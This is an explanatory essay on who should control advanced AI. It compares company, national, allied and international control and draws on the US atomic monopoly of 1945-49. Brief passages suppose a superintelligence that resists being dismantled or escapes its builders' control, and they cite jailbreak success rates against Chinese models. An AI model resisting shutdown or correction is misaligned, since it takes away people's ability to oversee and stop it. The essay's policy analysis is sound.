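# Who should control advanced AI: the arguments for and against control by one nation or one company

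## What it means to control advanced AI, and who controls it now

A handful of companies, most of them American, build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Many people expect one of these companies to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as people do, but they disagree about who should control it. One camp wants the United States to build AGI first, through companies it backs or through its own project. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper that opposes such a race, reports that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who head the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, both say a more democratic world depends on democracies building AGI before authoritarian states do. The paper also notes that in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like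 program" to acquire AGI.

Others object, for conflicting reasons. Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), argues that every revolution in information technology brings calls for the state to manage it, and he sees AI as another case. The journalist Spencer Ackerman, in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), wants the state to take over because he likens AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold. Karpf, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), doubts that the industry, or Amodei in particular, should set the speed of its own work. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes a design in its note *An international project to develop AGI* that would leave no single country in control.

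### Five powers in one word

These writers all use the word "control", which covers five separate powers: to build a system, to own it, to decide who may use it, to decide what they may use it for, and to stop it.

Few organisations can afford to build advanced AI. A company makes an AI model by running a learning program over vast amounts of data, which takes data centres full of specialised chips, hardware known as compute. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, his testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, Chan (2026) compared the $650 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend this year with the $53 billion that Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to spend over three years. A government that builds no AI itself can still limit who does. US export controls, legal limits on selling technology abroad, stop Chinese companies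 from buying the best chips and chipmaking machines.

Training an AI model produces a very large file of numbers, the model's weights. Owning that file and the company that made it brings the profits and the right to choose the managers, but not necessarily much else. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests that the US president might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to make AI companies accept government contracts. The result could come close to nationalization even though shareholders would keep their shares.

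Controlling a model includes deciding who has access to it and what they may use it for. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* reports that in 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, and offered it only to selected technology companies and to organisations responsible for critical software. The US military was already an Anthropic customer when the two fell out over the company's refusal to allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

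Stopping AI can mean calling off a training run, blocking or withdrawing a release, or shutting down a system in operation. A government can have this power without owning shares in the developer or employing any engineers, much as an aviation regulator can ground an aircraft it did not build.

Some developers give up powers over a model by publishing its weights, as many Chinese companies do. Anyone can then download the weights, alter them and run the model on their own machines. Nobody can decide who uses that model or for what, or recall the copies.

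### The possible controllers

The table runs from the least centralized arrangement to the most, and gives each power to whoever would hold it.

| Controller | Build | Own | Decide who uses it | Decide what for | Stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing companies | Each company | Shareholders | Each company | Each company, within the law | Each company, for its own models |
| National champion | The favoured company | Shareholders, perhaps with a state stake | The company, with the state as a privileged customer | The company, in bargaining with the state | The company; the state by withdrawing its favour |
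| Companies under soft nationalization | The companies | Shareholders | The companies, within government licences | The companies, on government terms | The companies and the government |
| Centralized government project | The government, through staff or contractors | The government, or the contractors' shareholders | The government | The government | The government |
| Allied project | Contractors to the member states | The joint organisation | Members, by vote | Members, by vote | Members, jointly or singly |
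| International body | The body, if it runs a project | The body, if it runs a project | The body, if it runs a project | The body, if it runs a project | The body, as far as states allow |

A company can halt its own work on advanced AI, but its competitors carry on, so no single company can stop development. Amodei wants a law for this reason. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes him as saying, "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

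A national champion is a private company that a government favours and protects so that it leads on the nation's behalf. The Cairo Review applies the term to Intel, the American chipmaker in which the US government has taken a stake. Such a company may formally keep all five powers, but it will find some government requests hard to refuse because it depends on the state for contracts, permits and electricity.

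Soft nationalization means government control through contracts, licences, security rules and export law, without ownership. The Cairo Review predicts that it will advance in stages. Mandatory reports and tests let officials see what the companies are doing but transfer no power to the state. Rules requiring permission for training runs and releases give the state a say over who may use a model and the power to stop a run or release. Classified development and reserved capacity then let the state decide the purpose of much of the work. Throughout, the companies keep building the models and remain owned by their shareholders.

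A centralized project is a single national or allied effort that replaces the competing companies at the frontier, meaning those that build the most capable models of the day. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* places the national version, in which the government directly controls AGI development, at the extreme end of what Washington might do. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares possible builders and rates a national project as perhaps the most secure, but also as a concentration of power that someone could use against democracy.

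An allied project would concentrate the technology but share authority over it among several countries. The most concrete design, from Forethought, is modelled on Intelsat, the organisation through which governments jointly ran a satellite network. Nine founding states would hire one or more companies to build AGI and would forbid large training runs elsewhere without the new organisation's approval. The organisation would own the models. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to carry any ordinary decision alone. Releasing a model, choosing the contractor or changing the limits on the AI's conduct would take two-thirds of the votes, which would require support from both the United States and other members. The leaders of every founding state would also have access to kill switches in the data centres, so the power to shut the AI down would be shared much more widely than the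 power to direct it.

An international body could be limited to inspection. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, has suggested a US-led mechanism that might include China, and pointed to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that civilian nuclear programmes do not feed weapons programmes. An inspectorate would build and own nothing, and would hold at most part of the power to stop, since even the nuclear agency cannot close a plant and has to report violations to the UN Security Council. A UN-led project that built AGI itself would hold all five powers. Forethought lists this option but does not favour it.

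### Why AGI might differ from an ordinary industry

How much control over AI matters depends on what one expects AI to become. Definitions of AGI vary. Forethought reserves the term for AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise, a much higher bar than "most intellectual work". Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. In September 2026, however, President Trump ordered the US federal government to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage, as reported by Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. A government paper that uses the term may therefore be about quite ordinary software.

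An intelligence explosion is very fast progress that results from AI doing the research that improves AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sets out the reasoning behind it. Human experts limit the pace of research, but once AI systems do most of the work, each better system speeds up the search for the next, and the leader pulls further ahead. Suppose a rival trails by six months, and research at the leading company becomes ten times as fast. In the six months the rival needs to reach the same point, the leader does five years of work at the old pace. It is uncertain whether progress would compound like this. Forethought's note drafts a treaty around the possibility, but its author has come to give more weight to a relatively muted explosion.

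A lead is how far one country's or company's best AI is ahead of a rival's. A lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals is a decisive strategic advantage. People who expect this think superiority in AI would bring military superiority, for example through cyberattacks that disable an enemy's means of retaliation or missile defences good enough to undo nuclear deterrence. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. Those who expect loss of control largely share the first group's forecast of rapid progress, as Amadori and colleagues observe, but disagree with them about whether the builders of a superintelligence could keep control of it. If they could not, none of the controllers in the table would hold any of the five powers for long.

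In an ordinary industry such as oil, the state can tax or break up a monopoly that behaves badly, and competitors can catch up with it. In an intelligence explosion, both remedies might fail, because competitors would fall further behind every month and the owner might become stronger than the state trying to restrain it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that the first project to build AGI could grow into a de facto world government. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) compares AI to nuclear weapons, which also reshaped geopolitics. In a later essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that loss of control depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see inside it, and whether they are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. This implies that someone must have the power to hold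 a model back before a problem appears.

Many people, however, think AI will take over much human work but leave the economy and the military balance recognisable. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, flatly rejects the comparison of its products with atomic bombs. Chan thinks Chinese policymakers want AI in factories, hospitals and government offices, and are not aiming at AGI. For people with these expectations, control of AI is mostly a matter of competition law, safety standards and trade policy.

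### Who holds what in December 2026

Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are at the frontier. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI also build large models. The leading Chinese developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, trailed the best American models by several months or more when Chan testified in April.

Shareholders own the American companies, which build their models and mostly decide who may use them and for what. Altman has proposed that leading AI companies give US sovereign funds a 5% stake, according to Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*.

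It is harder to say who can halt advanced AI. On paper, the companies can. They signed a one-page accord at the White House in September that leaves them to police themselves. Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, points out that the accord provides for no public authority to receive reports or impose sanctions. Anthropic has used this power at least once. Its chief executive disclosed a training delay in November, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The government also intervenes behind the scenes. The National Security Agency scrutinises unreleased models, and the administration has rejected or pulled back several, according to VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*. The administration also asked the companies to pause mathematical work that might help to break encryption,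 but it is unclear whether all of them did, so some of its power may amount to no more than a request. Cloud companies, which rent out the compute, also have some influence. Amazon's cloud business reportedly alerted officials to the possible misuse of an Anthropic model, which the government then restricted.

In China, too, private companies build and own the leading models. The state steers them through model registration, procurement and the allocation of compute, and according to the Cairo Review, it can compel cooperation more easily than Washington can. But neither government can recall published weights once people abroad have copied them. Washington's controls on chips also give it some power over what Chinese companies can build.

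Most other governments have little control over AI beyond regulating it on their own territory. The exceptions are the places that chipmaking depends on. Forethought counts Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany as essential to the supply chain. If any of them threatened to withhold machines or chips, it would affect who can build advanced AI. Görgen writes that the governments of the Global South watch from the sidelines.

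## How the United States justified its monopoly on the atomic bomb

The United States was the only country with an atomic bomb from the summer of 1945 until August 1949. American leaders justified building the bomb with a denial argument, the claim that one must build or hold a weapon before a worse actor does. They justified keeping it with a stewardship claim, saying they held a dangerous technology on behalf of everyone, including people who had no say. People who want the United States to control the most powerful AI use both arguments.

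### The fear of a German bomb

In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee, feared that Germany would be the first to build an atomic bomb. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, the year before. Szilard drafted a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt, and Albert Einstein signed it. The letter called "extremely powerful bombs of a new type" conceivable but far from certain (Carnegie Endowment, 2005). Its evidence about Germany was thin. Einstein (1939) had heard that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized, and he noted that a senior German official's son worked at a Berlin institute that was repeating American experiments. Einstein's requests were modest. He wanted Roosevelt to secure uranium ore, appoint someone to deal with the physicists and help fund their research (Library of Congress, 2020).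 The letter didn't reach Roosevelt until October, and the Manhattan Project, the full-scale effort to build a bomb, began in 1942.

Germany never came close to building a bomb. Its army gave up hope of a wartime bomb in 1942, and its physicists never got a reactor to work. Allied investigators learned this from papers they captured in Strasbourg in November 1944. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, had joined the project only because he feared a German bomb. He went back to England when he heard that the Germans had abandoned theirs. The biography *Joseph Rotblat* quotes him as saying that "my presence there was no longer justified". According to *Retrospective*, Holdren's obituary in the journal *Science*, he was the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds. Rotblat later said that many colleagues who stayed had told him they were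 simply curious to see whether the bomb would work. Others thought it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and a few worried about their careers.

Officials already had other uses for the bomb in mind. Two months before the discovery in Strasbourg, Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed that they might use it against Japan, which had no realistic prospect of building one. Their agreement, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), also rejected telling the world about the project in order to seek international control, and called for enquiries into the activities of Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist who had been urging openness. The following April, the project's military director, Leslie Groves, gave the new president, Harry Truman, a justification that no longer depended on beating a particular enemy to the bomb. In *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary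 of War Stimson*, Groves (1945) wrote that the bomb would shorten the war, and that if the United States kept its lead in atomic weapons, it would be much safer and world peace would be much more likely.

Some of the project's own scientists thought that using the bomb would put any lasting peace at risk. In June 1945 a seven-member committee at the Chicago laboratory, including Szilard, made this case to the government in *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). The committee wanted the United States to demonstrate the bomb on uninhabited ground before representatives of other nations, instead of dropping it on Japan without warning. They expected other countries to have bombs within ten years, so secrecy could protect America only briefly. They argued that a surprise attack would destroy the trust that an international agreement required and give an unlimited arms race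 "a flying start". Even if a race was inevitable, they argued, the United States should delay it, because its own head start would grow in the meantime.

The Franck committee reported too late, ten days after the government's advisers had recommended using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). Arms Control Wonk (2011), a blog on nuclear policy, notes that the committee's report failed to persuade the advisers, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos.

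### From trustee to "sacred trust"

Truman's *Radio Report to the American People on the Potsdam Conference* (1945) argued both for keeping the bomb from others and for holding it in trust. He gave the address on 9 August, the day the second bomb destroyed Nagasaki. He said that America had felt compelled to build the bomb because its enemies were searching for it too, and that "We know now how close they were to finding it." But his government had known for nine months that the Germans were nowhere near. Truman said that Britain, Canada and the United States, which shared the secret, would not reveal it until there was a way to control the bomb. "We must constitute ourselves trustees of this new force," he said, to prevent its misuse and turn it to the service of mankind.

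Truman used the better-known phrase on 27 October, in a speech in Central Park, New York. Time magazine reported his words as "this new power of destruction we regard as a sacred trust". He said that American possession of the bomb threatened nobody, that the world knew this from the country's conduct in two wars, and that Americans hoped one day to see atomic weapons outlawed.

The Covenant of the League of Nations had already used the expression "sacred trust" for the colonies that the victors of the First World War took from the losers. The United Nations Charter, in force for three days when Truman spoke, used it for territories that did not yet govern themselves. Both documents required the governing powers to report to an international body, but Truman's trust had no such supervision. It also had fewer trustees than the three countries he had named in August. The Truman Library's *Cabinet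 Meeting, Friday, October 26, 1945* (1945), a set of notes from a cabinet discussion, records Truman saying that he did not know how many bombs the country had.

Truman had already heard an argument for sharing control. Stimson (1945), the Secretary of War, who had overseen the Manhattan Project, made it in *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, written on 11 September. He expected the Soviet Union to build its own bomb whatever America did, and thought it mattered far less whether this took four years or twenty than whether the Soviets were willing partners by then. If Washington went on negotiating with "this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip", they would grow more suspicious and work harder on a bomb. He proposed that the United States, after talking to Britain, make Moscow a direct offer. America would stop making and improving bombs if the other two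 did the same, and would lock away its existing bombs if all three promised never to use one without the others' consent. He admitted this was a gamble on Soviet good faith, which might bring a Soviet bomb a little sooner.

As recently as July, Stimson had wanted to use the American head start to obtain political reform in Russia before sharing anything. By September he had decided that such demands would cause resentment and make agreement less likely. He also warned against making the offer at a large conference of nations, because he thought the Soviets would not take it seriously there.

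The cabinet discussed Stimson's proposal on 21 September. Most of those who took a side agreed with him, according to the Truman Library's notes, *Cabinet Meeting, Friday, September 21, 1945* (1945). Stimson told them that America had no secret to give away, since "the secret will give itself away". Fred Vinson, the Treasury Secretary, feared that America would give everything and receive nothing, and recalled how it had scrapped its navy before the Japanese attack. The Attorney General wanted to go on carrying "a big stick". Part of the quarrel was over showing the Russians how to manufacture a bomb, which Stimson had never recommended, as Patterson pointed out afterwards in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman*. But Stimson was retiring, and the Secretary of State, James Byrnes, had begged him not to raise international consultation, according to State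 Department minutes from October. Truman chose to work through the new United Nations, the kind of forum Stimson had advised against.

### The offer to give up the bomb

In March 1946 a board of consultants chaired by David Lilienthal, working under Dean Acheson of the State Department, produced the American plan for international control, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. The consultants thought inspectors alone would fail, because a country that owned uranium mines and reactors for peaceful purposes could use them to make bombs. They proposed that an international authority own the dangerous parts of the industry.

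Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised plan to the United Nations on 14 June. *The Baruch Plan* (1946) proposed an international authority that would take control of the world's uranium and thorium, run every plant that made bomb material in dangerous quantities, and be the only body allowed to study atomic explosives. Nations could run research reactors and other safer facilities under licence. Cheating would be easy to recognise, because anyone else who ran a dangerous plant would be breaking the rules, whatever purpose they gave. The authority would spread its plants and stocks around the world. Baruch estimated that a country that seized a plant on its territory might still need about a year to make a bomb, or less if it had prepared in secret, which would give other countries time to act.

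Baruch added "immediate, swift, and sure" penalties to the consultants' design and proposed that no permanent member of the Security Council be able to use its veto to protect a violator. The plan would take effect in stages, and the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the system of control was working.

On 19 June the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, with a treaty that would ban atomic weapons first and leave control for later. Countries would destroy their stocks within three months of ratification and keep the veto, according to an American government summary in the ICAAD collection. In a speech the following February, printed in the UN Security Council's *Security Council Official Records* (1947), Gromyko called the American plan one-sided and said it aimed at a monopoly. He complained that it put off banning the bomb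 indefinitely, until every detail of control was in place.

Each side wanted the other to make the first concession. Baruch's plan required the Soviets to open their territory and halt their own research while America kept its bombs and its knowledge. Gromyko wanted America to destroy all its bombs, though it would have had no way to check whether the Soviets were building their own. The UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the main principles of the American plan by ten votes to none in December 1946, but the Soviet Union abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet participation.

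A fairer offer might not have succeeded either. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. Documents from Stalin's papers suggest that he and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable, according to the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*. Stimson's private approach was never tried, so we can't know what it would have achieved.

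While the talks continued, Congress shut out Britain, America's closest partner. At Quebec in 1943, Roosevelt and Churchill had promised not to use the bomb against anyone else without each other's consent, according to State Department records. Their 1944 agreement promised "full collaboration" after the war until both governments chose to end it. Few people in Congress knew about either promise. The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946, gave the US government ownership of all bomb material in the country. It also forbade officials to share secret atomic information with any foreign state, including Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the bomb. Truman's first group of trustees had lasted less than a year. The British government decided in January 1947 to make its own bomb and tested it in 1952. Full cooperation resumed only in 1958.

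### What four years of monopoly achieved

The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the United States to use its monopoly while it lasted. In *The Atomic Bomb and the Prevention of War* (1946), he argued that only a world government with the sole right to major weapons could prevent an atomic war. He wanted America and its allies to found one and press the Soviet Union to join, even at the risk of war. He expected the Soviets to give in, but thought that if they refused, war would come sooner or later anyway and would be far worse once both sides had the bomb. Russell denied for years that he had held this view, but he admitted it in a 1959 BBC interview and said that nobody can make such a threat without being prepared to carry it out.

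The threat of preventive force was weaker than it sounded. The United States had only about ten bombs in mid-1946, and Truman told his cabinet that the demobilisation of the army had turned into disintegration. The Harmon report, a secret 1949 study for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, concluded that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would not by themselves make the Soviet Union surrender.

The monopoly ended on 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a close copy of the Nagasaki bomb. That was four years after Hiroshima, the low end of the four to twenty years that experts had given Stimson. Espionage helped the Soviet program. The Y-12 National Security Complex, the Tennessee plant that enriched uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, says information from Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team, was a key factor in Soviet progress.

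The bomb may have hastened Japan's surrender, though historians disagree about how much it mattered compared with the Soviet declaration of war that same week. Churchill said in 1949 that only the American bomb had kept the Soviets from overrunning western Europe. The bomb may well have made Stalin more cautious, but there is little evidence that he was planning an invasion. The monopoly did not prevent the 1948 communist coup in Czechoslovakia or the blockade of Berlin, and it did not win Soviet consent to international control.

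The United States had a mixed record as steward of the bomb. It used no atomic bomb in war after Nagasaki, even though for four years no other country could have retaliated with one, and that counts in Truman's favour. But he had also promised to hold the bomb only until the world could control it, and international control was never established. Five months after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, he ordered work on the hydrogen bomb.

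A more modest agreement, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, took effect in 1970. It lets the United States, Russia (then the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China keep their weapons for the time being, because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections. In return, they get a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and all members promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

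Nearly every country has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and far fewer have built the bomb than many people feared in the 1960s. But the treaty sets no deadline for disarmament, and more than half a century later the five countries it recognises as nuclear powers still have their weapons. India, which never signed, has long complained of "nuclear apartheid", a permanent division between states that may have the bomb and states that may not. Underlying this complaint is the fact that the five decide for themselves when to disarm, and nobody can make them. Defenders of the treaty reply that unequal rules are better than dozens of nuclear powers, and that members without weapons are safer when their neighbours have none either.

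### How far AI resembles the bomb

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studied the years from 1944 to 1951 for lessons about other technologies. They found that radical plans for international control can attract wide support, but that some of that support may be shallow or cynical. As with AI, scientists warned early about their own work, fear of a rival sped it up, and the leader did not know how long its lead would last. Those who propose a Manhattan Project for AI have the first half of this history in mind. But AI differs from the bomb in several ways that affect both justifications.

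One difference between the atomic bomb and AI is ownership. Companies such as DuPont ran some of the bomb's factories, but they worked under contract to the government, which owned the product. Truman could therefore call the United States a trustee of the bomb. Private shareholders own the leading American AI companies, so before a president could make the same claim about AI, the government would have to take control of the technology or reach an agreement with its owners. The companies can also claim to be trustees themselves, which no contractor did in 1945.

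Atomic energy and AI also differ in their civilian uses. *Truman Reports, "It is an Atomic Bomb"* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2006) reprints Truman's announcement of the bombing of Hiroshima, in which he said that atomic energy could not yet compete commercially with coal or oil. Secrecy therefore deprived ordinary people of little at first, though Abe Fortas, an official at the Interior Department, warned the cabinet that it would hold back industrial uses. Hospitals, offices and software companies already use AI, so a monopoly or a ban would take something away from the people who use it. Baruch could draw his line between dangerous and harmless activities at plants that made enough material for a bomb. Such a line is harder to draw for AI, because a model that finds flaws in software can help both the engineers who repair them and the criminals who exploit them.

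AI is also much easier to copy than the bomb was. The US government published an official account of the bomb's physics in August 1945. Time explained in 1947 that after this, no basic secret was left, only many industrial ones. The Soviets had that account and their spies' reports, but still needed years to find uranium and build reactors. Someone who steals an AI model's weights has the finished product. Running it for millions of users or training a better one still takes a lot of compute, so advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium. But a small group could do damage with a stolen model on far less hardware.

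The bomb also had no aims of its own. It could go off by accident or fall into the wrong hands, but it could not resist people who wanted to dismantle it. A superintelligence might, and if its builders lost control of it, their rivals would be in the same danger as their own citizens. In 1939 it mattered whether Germany or the United States got the bomb first, but it would matter much less who first built an AI that nobody could control. Stewardship would also be harder. Stimson could offer to lock America's bombs away because a bomb stays where people put it, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that of a superintelligence.

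## The case for keeping the United States and its allies ahead

When Einstein warned Roosevelt about a German bomb, he had little to go on. People who make the denial argument about AI can point to a rival in plain view, whose best models are only a few months behind the American ones, according to Tuquero (2026), in *Trump says the U.S. leads China 'by a lot' in AI*. Their argument has five premises:

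1. AI will soon give whoever leads in it great military and political power.
2. Somebody will build such AI, whatever the United States does.
3. If the United States and its allies fall behind, the likeliest leader is an authoritarian state, above all China.
4. That state would use AI to repress its own people and coerce other countries.
5. A lead held by democracies would prevent this at an acceptable cost.

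If all five are true, the United States and its allies should stay ahead.

### Premise by premise

The belief that AI will bring great power rests on what a government could do with a vast supply of machine experts. Amodei imagines 100 million geniuses in a data centre, with 10 million each working on military strategy, weapons research, drone production and other tasks. He thinks a nation three years behind might resemble medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, gives an example from an existing model. The makers of the Firefox browser got early access to Mythos Preview, Anthropic's flaw-finding model, and fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, Beijing could have used it to break into American infrastructure. That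 would have been a serious advantage, but a much smaller one than Amodei describes.

The US Treasury stated the second premise when it answered calls for a halt with "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". Stefan Bauschard attacks much of Amodei's reasoning in *The Race to What?* (2026) but agrees that America cannot simply stop while China continues, though this leaves open how fast America should go.

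China is the obvious rival because, as Anthropic points out, it is the only country besides the United States with well-funded companies trying to build the most advanced AI. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thought many people were complacent about China's chances. He argued in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*, that China could build power stations and data centres faster than America and steal whatever methods it lacked.

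Dictators have always depended on police officers, censors and soldiers, who can refuse orders or change sides. Anthropic thinks powerful AI could remove that dependence and allow repression on a far greater scale. It cites Xinjiang, the region in western China where security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric records and surveillance of communications. Aschenbrenner imagines robot police that always obey one leader, which would end coups and popular uprisings. Past dictatorships all fell eventually, but he fears that one armed with superintelligence might not.

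The evidence for what the Chinese government does at home is much better than the evidence for what it would do abroad with superior AI. Aschenbrenner concedes that he does not know the government's intentions and that it might leave other countries alone, but he thinks the stakes are too high to rely on that.

The claim that a democratic lead would prevent all this is the weakest of the five when it comes to repression. A government does not need the world's best model to spy on its own citizens, and last year's may be good enough. An American lead would therefore protect Taiwan or Japan from coercion better than it would protect people in Xinjiang. Chip controls might help them a little more, since watching a large population also takes compute. Critics say that trying to stay ahead makes AI more dangerous for everyone. Supporters answer that a close race would be more dangerous still,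 and that a comfortable lead is the best way to avoid one.

### What Aschenbrenner, Anthropic and the White House want

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to give a war-winning advantage, like the one the American-led coalition had over Iraq in the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and about as many troops and tanks as the coalition, but the coalition's weapons and sensors were far more advanced. It won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could compress decades of weapons research into a few years, so a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the coalition's technology was. Better sensors and swarms of tiny drones might even find and disable a rival's nuclear weapons before anyone launched them.

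He also says he wants democracies to win because he does not know what the right values are, and free societies can experiment, compete and correct their mistakes. A dictator with superintelligence could permanently impose one set of values.

Aschenbrenner considers an early treaty unrealistic. If a lead of a few months could be decisive, each side would be tempted to cheat and would expect the other to do the same. He wants the United States to have a lead of about two years, so that it could pause for six months during an intelligence explosion to check that its systems are safe. With a lead of only two months, he thinks it would keep racing. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later review of his forecasts, finds that he was more accurate about computing and energy than about politics. He had expected the US government to treat AI as a security emergency, but it loosened its export controls.

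Anthropic's version, published in May 2026, is less warlike. The company dislikes the word "race" because it suggests a finish line. It instead describes a continuing contest in four areas: the intelligence of the models, their adoption at home, their distribution abroad, and political stability while the economy changes.

Its paper describes two versions of 2028. In the good one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing, because Washington has cut off China's remaining routes to American chips and models. China doesn't match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030, and democracies use the time to set rules for AI. In the bad one, Chinese models are only a few months behind. The Chinese government adopts them in its economy and army faster than democracies do, its hackers break into infrastructure around the world, and Chinese companies sell cheap models and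 data centres to poorer countries.

Anthropic argues that the lead also makes caution possible. In a close race, it says, companies would rush to release new models without proper testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate them. The company supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety but expects them to go best when America is well ahead. It also says that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. Only three of the 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations by last year, and US government testers found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when they used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for American models.

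Those figures are a reason to worry about carelessly built Chinese models, but they are not evidence that American companies would use a bigger lead to slow down. In September, when America was ahead of China, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and that commercial incentives could turn competition into a race to the bottom. Much of the pressure on Anthropic comes from OpenAI and Google, and an extra year's lead over China would not relieve it. That is why Amodei also wants companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to the pace of development, with help from governments where competition law is an obstacle.

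The Trump administration aims higher and says less about safety. In his foreword to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the president calls it imperative to "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan's introduction says victory will bring a new era of human flourishing, competitiveness and security "for the American people". In September 2026 reporters asked Trump whether the industry should slow down. He replied that America was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", quoted in ChinaTechNews's *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). He also suggested that winning would help deal with the risks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026).

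It isn't obvious what winning the AI race means. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, said that "the metric is market share", meaning the share of the world that uses American chips, models and applications, according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025). Aschenbrenner has a different contest in mind. A country could have the most capable models and still lose customers to cheaper ones, as America does in Anthropic's bad scenario for 2028. Bauschard asks advocates of a lead to say which capabilities they want to lead in, by how much and for how long, and to explain how a slightly better model would lead to military domination.

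### Insurance, bargaining power or dominance

The answers to Bauschard's questions depend on what the lead is for. Its advocates have three aims that they often treat as one, though the aims need different justifications.

A country might want a lead as insurance, so that it is not at a rival's mercy and has extra time if a dangerous model needs more work. Ordinary self-defence justifies the first aim, without requiring other countries to trust America with their future. But rough equality might be enough to deter an attack, as it was for most of the Cold War. The reason to be further ahead is the extra time, which helps only if the leader is prepared to use it. Aschenbrenner writes that the leader could "cash in" part of its lead to get safety right. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. He hopes to gain that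 time without giving up America's lead, by coordinating a slowdown among companies in democracies and keeping the best chips away from China.

A lead can also provide bargaining power. Aschenbrenner would offer China a deal once it was clear America was going to win. America would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept limits on dangerous AI and common safety rules. He compares this with the bargain behind the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Anthropic likewise expects a lead to get democracies better terms from authoritarian states.

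Advocates of seeking a lead for this purpose have to show that a rival will concede more to a stronger opponent, and that the stronger side will really give something up. Baruch's plan ran into trouble over the second point, because America would give up its bombs only at the end. Aschenbrenner's deal would require even more trust, because if superintelligence is as powerful as he expects, China would have no way to make America keep its promise.

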